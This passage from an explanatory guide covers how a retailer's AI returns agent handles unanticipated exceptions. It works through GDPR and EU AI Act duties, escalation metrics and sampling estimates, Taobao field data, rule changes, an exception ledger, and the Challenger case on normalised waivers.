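
The framework recommends that a company's contracts with outside suppliers set terms for security, performance and data protection. The company should also ask for identity tokens for each agent and logs of tool calls. If the supplier can't provide these, the company should consider another product or limit what the agent does, for example by keeping it away from sensitive data. Customers should be told at the start of a conversation that they are dealing with an agent, what it may decide, and which human to contact if they are unhappy with a decision. The framework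 advises logging high-risk activities first and making sure that nobody can delete evidence of failures, but its logging advice sets no retention period.

Official guidance may matter in a dispute even when it is voluntary. A tribunal deciding whether a company took reasonable care could consider what the guidance recommended at the time, though it would not have to.

### The heater refusal under the GDPR

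Suppose the retailer sells the heater in Germany, and the agent refuses the day-45 claim with no person involved. The GDPR applies because the agent used the customer's name, order and message. The refusal is automated, so Article 22 applies if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on her.

The retailer would argue that it doesn't, because a refusal under a voluntary returns policy takes away no legal right and €340 is far less than a mortgage. The authorities' guidelines give examples such as refused credit, lost job opportunities and access to health services, and a late return doesn't look much like any of them. The customer could point to the mobile contract in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which was worth only €10 a month. But nobody had asked the Court of Justice whether that sum was significant enough, and refusing someone credit reflects a judgment about them that may affect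 them elsewhere. Her better argument is that the refusal may leave a dangerous product in her home because she can't afford to replace it. The retailer would probably win over an ordinary late return, but the answer is much less certain for the heater.

If a reviewer approved the agent's recommendation, the customer would also have to show that the reviewer's role was nominal. The decision record could help her by showing that the reviewer saw only the 30-day rule and agreed at 14:12, but one quick approval wouldn't prove that the reviewer never disagrees.

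If she wins on both points and the retailer can rely on the contract exception, the retailer must let her reach a person, put her case and contest the refusal. If she asks, it must also explain which principles it applied to her data. Article 22 doesn't require the person she reaches to pay her or look for a recall, so someone who conscientiously applied the same policy could refuse her again.

The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which isn't about AI, would help her more. It requires the business responsible for a recall, often the manufacturer, to offer consumers a free, effective and timely remedy. Consumers can normally choose between at least two of repair, replacement and a refund, which must be at least the product's value and no less than the price they paid. A shop's 30-day limit doesn't cancel that right. The retailer may not owe her the money itself, but telling her that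 "no exception applies" could lead her to believe that nobody does. The retailer's policy had no rule for recalls, so the agent would have needed to consult product-safety law to find one.

### What falls outside these laws

Most commercial exceptions are more like the late return than the refused loan. A disputed delivery charge, a damaged shirt or a missed discount rarely affects anyone enough to trigger Article 22 or its British successor. Annex III lists none of them, so the AI Act's rules on oversight, logs and explanations wouldn't apply even after December 2027. American credit law doesn't cover them either, because it applies only to credit.

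The GDPR protects people, so a supplier that is a limited company can't use Article 22 to challenge an agent's refusal to pay its invoice. Annex III of the EU AI Act covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not handling a claim for a flooded kitchen. Refusing that claim could still be significant enough to fall under Article 22.

A few duties apply to nearly everyone. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has required providers of systems that interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. This duty applies whatever the system's risk class (Goodwin, *Not Delayed, Not Deferred*, 2026), so it covers the returns agent. Contract, consumer and product-safety law apply to an agent's decisions as they do to a clerk's, and tax law may require the company to keep the invoice.

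When two companies dispute an invoice, however, none of the AI or data-protection rules described here requires the buyer to have a person decide, give a reason for refusing the invoice, or log how its agent reached that decision. A supplier that wants these things has to negotiate them into the contract before a dispute arises.

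## Measuring how exceptions are handled and changing the rules

The invented retailer can comply with a law or a contract and still handle exceptions badly. It can track six measures each month, but any of them can improve while the handling stays the same or gets worse.

| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead | What to check alongside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation rate | Cases passed to a person, divided by all cases | The agent treats strange cases as ordinary ones | Missed exceptions |
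| Escalations that needed a person | Those where the person supplied a fact, authority or a rule, divided by all escalations | Reviewers label routine confirmations as difficult | A second person's labels for a sample |
| Missed exceptions | Cases the agent closed but should have escalated, estimated from a sample | The checker sees only what the agent saw | Recall lists and other outside information |
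| Time to decision | Time from the customer's first message to the final answer | Staff close cases early and reopen them under new numbers | The slowest 5%, and repeat contacts |
| Reversals on appeal | Decisions reversed, divided by appeals | The retailer makes it hard to appeal | The number of appeals, and a sample of refusals nobody appealed |
| Cases with no owner | Open cases that no named person has accepted | Software fills in a default name | Whether that person knows about the case and can decide it |

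Suppose customers appeal 40 of 2,000 refusals and the retailer reverses ten. More than ten refusals may have been wrong, since customers didn't appeal the other 1,960. But applying the 25% reversal rate to all 2,000, which gives 500 wrong refusals, could overestimate the errors because customers with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal.

The retailer should separately count the escalations that needed a person because of missing facts, missing authority or missing rules. If reviewers approve 99% of refunds between $200 and $250, the agent's limit may be too low, or the reviewers may be approving requests without reading them. Those approvals don't justify letting the agent decide cases that no rule covers.

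### When the escalation rate falls

If the agent escalates 400 cases a month instead of 600, it may be making fewer unnecessary escalations, or it may be missing cases it can't settle. A new model may have caused the change. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that the implied threshold for escalating differed by 25 percentage points between two sizes of Qwen3.5, and by 38 points between GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini. The tests used simple two-way predictions, but they suggest that a supplier's update could change the escalation rate even if customers send the same cases.

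The retailer can run the old and new models on the same past cases, such as 200 that needed a person and 200 that didn't. The new model is better if it escalates fewer of the cases that didn't need a person and as many of the cases that did. If it escalates fewer of the cases that needed a person, it is missing more exceptions. Like the errors planted for reviewers, these cases cover only problems the retailer already knows about.

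### Rates from real deployments

Published escalation rates vary widely. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026) cites data from Baumann and colleagues in which software agents escalated 1% to 3% of the time. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment on Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao in which people took over in 65% of the chats that an agent had started. The experiment ran in August 2024 with 647 customer-service workers. The agent received only standardised questions, which made up 5.8% of all chats.

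The researchers compared 11,069 of the agent's chats with similar ones that people had handled from the start.

| What happened | Share of chats | Length | Customers who came back within seven days | Rating out of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finished alone | 35.0% | 64.6% shorter | No clear change | 0.86 lower |
| Software escalated a problem beyond the agent's ability | 44.1% | 19.1% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
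| Software escalated a frustrated or doubtful customer | 8.6% | 40.8% longer | Up 6 percentage points | 0.93 lower |
| A person took over before the software escalated | 12.3% | 9.5% longer | Down 3.2 points (weak evidence) | 0.52 lower |

A company that measured success only by chats closed without a person would count the chats in the first row as successes, although customers rated them much lower. The frustrated customers mostly reached a person late in the chat, and the workers then sent fewer messages and did less to find a solution. Wang and colleagues think the workers saw these chats as beyond repair. Pay may also have mattered, since workers apparently earned no quality bonus on the standardised questions.

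These comparisons rely on matching, because nobody assigned chats to the four groups at random. Repeat contact is also an imperfect measure of whether the agent solved the problem, since customers who accept a wrong refusal don't write again.

Vendors' figures need more caution. Aissist.io, which sells customer-service agents, says in its press release *New 2026 Benchmark Maps AI Customer Service Performance Across Six Industries* (2026) that vendors advertise resolution rates of 67% to 90%, while independent aggregates put the median near 41%. It estimates that counting every conversation that never reached a person as resolved, including those where the customer gave up, inflates the rate by 20 to 40 percentage points. Another vendor, Liveops (2026), surveyed 1,000 American adults and found that 59% had difficulty with handoffs because they had to explain the problem again. Measuring time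 to decision from the handoff would leave out the time customers spent on their first explanation.

### Estimating missed exceptions

Suppose a checker reads a random sample of 300 of the 9,400 cases the agent closes alone each month, and finds three that the agent should have escalated. That is 1% of the sample, which suggests about 94 missed exceptions a month.

The Wilson formula, used earlier for planted errors, gives a 95% interval of about 32 to 272. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) cites several statisticians who recommend this formula for small samples. The exact Clopper–Pearson method, which tends to produce wider intervals, gives 19 to 272.

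The retailer can also estimate what share of exceptions it catches. If 480 of the 600 escalated cases needed a person, it caught 480 of about 574 exceptions, or 84%. Given the interval for missed cases, the share could be anywhere from 64% to 94%. People who search large document collections face the same problem when they estimate how many relevant documents they have missed. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warns that a small sample of the documents left behind may contain no relevant ones and falsely suggest that the search found everything. Even if the agent missed 94 exceptions, a sample of 300 would contain none of them about 5% of the time.

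Month-to-month changes are hard to interpret too. If the checker found nine missed exceptions the next month instead of three, the retailer should look into it, but a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in seven. If ten months of samples contained 30 missed exceptions in 3,000 cases, pooling them would narrow the interval to between 66 and 134 a month. At 12 minutes a case, each monthly sample already takes 60 hours to check, so a larger one would take a lot of staff time.

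The estimate covers only exceptions that the checker can recognise, so it leaves out the refused heater claims if the checker can't see recalls.

### Searching for rare and severe cases

If the agent wrongly refused 12 heater owners last month, a random sample of 300 would include none of them about 68% of the time. At the earlier figure of $5,000 each, those errors would cost $60,000, more than five times the cost of 94 ordinary errors at $120 each.

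The retailer therefore needs to search for severe cases directly. Besides checking recall lists and sudden rises in returns, it could look for words such as "smoke" or "burn" in customers' messages. These searches cover only dangers that someone has thought of, so the random sample is still necessary. The retailer should keep the two sets of results separate, because adding cases found by searching would inflate the estimate for ordinary cases.

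### After the decision

After a person decides an unanticipated case, the retailer has to choose how to handle the next one. It can combine several approaches.

| Choice | When it fits | Who may make it | Example from the heater claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it as a single case | The facts are unlikely to recur | Case owner | A $20 voucher for a customer whom the agent turned away twice |
| Record a precedent | Similar cases are likely, but it is unclear which facts matter | Case owner, subject to the rule owner | A photograph is enough if the owner has thrown the heater away |
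| Write a rule | The answer should be the same every time | Rule owner | Refund any product on the recall list, whatever the date |
| Remove the cause | The same defect keeps producing exceptions | Owner of the process or data at fault | Add recalls to the order system |
| Narrow the agent's authority | The agent may repeat a harmful error | System owner | Block refusals for any product with a safety notice |

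A precedent guides later reviewers, who can depart from it if they give a reason. A rule leaves less room for judgment, and the agent may apply it thousands of times before anyone notices a mistake. Unless safety is at stake, it is usually better to record precedents and wait to write a rule until a few cases have shown which facts matter. Reviewers' reasons could also help fine-tune a model later.

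The system owner should be able to narrow the agent's authority immediately, without anyone else's approval. Widening it should also require the rule owner's agreement, because the agent will then apply the rule without a person involved.

### Trying a new rule on old cases

Before a rule takes effect, the retailer can run it on stored decision records and list every case that would have come out differently. For the recall rule, the list should include the heater owners the agent refused. The old records have no recall flag, so the software has to check their product numbers against the current recall list. The rule owner then decides whether to reopen those cases and how far back to go.

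The list may also include cases that nobody meant to change. Ripple-down rules, an older method of building expert systems, is designed to prevent such unintended changes. The software stores each rule with its "cornerstone case", the case that prompted someone to write it, according to a paper in the *Proceedings of the Pacific Knowledge Acquisition Workshop 2004*. When a rule gives a wrong answer, the expert adds an exception based on a feature that distinguishes the new case from the cornerstone. *Human-Centric Goal Reasoning with Ripple-Down Rules* (2024) describes a version in which a "because" clause records which case led to each change.

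Suppose the cornerstone case for the 30-day rule is a customer who tried to return a $340 vacuum cleaner on day 45 because they no longer wanted it. An exception for the recalled heater can't depend on the price or the date, because the two cases share both. It could depend on the recall. The condition "the product is a heater" would also distinguish the cases, but it would give a late refund to everyone who bought a heater and changed their mind. Running the rule on old cases would expose this mistake.

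### The exception ledger

The consultant Gleb Tsipursky proposed a simple way to collect the cases that should lead to such changes in Cognitive World's *AI Governance needs an exception ledger, not another approval committee*. An exception ledger is a short record of the occasions when a workflow couldn't safely finish without a person's judgment, correction or rescue. It leaves out routine reviews that confirm a correct result. Each entry has six fields, which for the heater might read:

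| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| What the system was trying to do | Settle a return |
| What triggered the exception | A recalled product, for which the policy had no rule |
| What the agent did next | Recommended refusal under the 30-day rule |
| What a person had to correct | The head of product safety reversed the refusal and approved $340 |
| What happened as a result | The customer waited five more days, and other owners may have received refusals |
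| Who owns the redesign | Manager of the returns workflow |

A full log may contain most of these facts, but they are scattered among thousands of ordinary cases. The ledger adds a judgment that the design failed and the name of someone who must fix it. The case number can link the entry to the full record.

Tsipursky recommends a weekly review by the process owner, someone who uses the system, the technical owner and a colleague from risk or compliance. They look for exceptions that share a cause, since ten different exceptions caused by one missing customer field are a single design problem. He suggests tracking how often exceptions recur, how much time people spend recovering from them, and how many recurring exceptions lead to a change. A company can try this on one workflow for a week, fix the most frequent or costly problem, and see whether it declines the following week.

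The proposal is easy to try, but Tsipursky adapted it from a book he is promoting and gives no results from companies that use it. The recurrence rate also falls if staff stop making entries. Tsipursky suggests treating an empty ledger as a warning if people still spend a lot of time fixing the agent's work. *Why health information technology safety problems remain invisible* describes how this happens in hospitals, where clinicians' successful workarounds hide software flaws. The ledger also misses refusals that nobody questioned, so the retailer should add the missed exceptions it finds through sampling and searching.

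### How a waiver becomes routine

In June 1985, the maker of the Space Shuttle's boosters found that a seal called an O-ring had failed during an April flight and that its backup had eroded. The booster project manager, Lawrence Mulloy, imposed a launch constraint, which required the problem to be resolved or justified before each flight. He then waived it six times in a row. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, senior managers reviewing Challenger's January 1986 flight knew about neither the constraint nor the waivers. Challenger broke apart on that flight, killing all seven people on board.

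Mulloy told the Commission that the reviews checked whether the latest damage was within NASA's "experience base", so past damage had become part of the standard for judging new damage. But Challenger launched at 31°F, and the coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this pattern the normalisation of deviance. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes it as the process by which departures from norms become ingrained in an organisation. Vaughan's book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 2015), first published in 1996, popularised the term. In it, she attributes the launch to a disastrous mistake rather than misconduct. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply the idea to AI companies and argue that a past success should count as precedent rather than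 proof. They acknowledge that the well-documented disasters they chose show how the process works but not how often it ends in failure.

A temporary exception can come to be treated as a permanent rule. Suppose a returns desk has a long queue after Christmas, and the workflow manager lets the agent refund up to $300 for a week. Nobody notices a problem, and she renews the permission. By March, new staff think $300 is the normal limit. *Control 3.12*, part of an unofficial set of controls for AI agents, calls for temporary exceptions that expire automatically. The payment system could enforce the expiry date and show how many times the permission has been renewed. Someone other than the manager who granted it should approve any second renewal, to avoid what happened at NASA before the Challenger accident, when Lawrence Mulloy both imposed a launch constraint and waived it.

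### Too many rules and too little practice

Turning every exception into a rule creates different problems. The retailer might refund all recalled products, deny late refunds to customers who return a lot, and require a photograph of any damaged item. A frequent returner who has thrown away a recalled heater then meets all three rules, and the agent has to guess which one takes priority. Staff may also start working around the rules. *I know I shouldn't but …*, a study of nurses, notes that workarounds to rules meant to reduce complexity end up increasing it.

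Testing a new rule on old cases can expose some conflicts if the software flags every case where two rules give different answers. The rule owner should also give each rule a review date and remove rules that no longer serve a purpose. A rule shouldn't be removed just because it hasn't been used, since a good recall rule may go unused for two years.

Each new rule also removes cases that reviewers learned from. Wang and colleagues share Bainbridge's concern about fading skills, though workers in the Alibaba experiment supervised the agent and also handled other chats from start to finish. Ratings for those other chats were 0.09 points higher than in the control group, perhaps because the workers had more attention to give them. Reviewers who no longer see ordinary late returns may also not notice when many of them suddenly involve the same heater. The retailer could include one in 20 of the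 newly automated cases among the ordinary returns that reviewers decide for practice, and compare their decisions with what the agent would have done.
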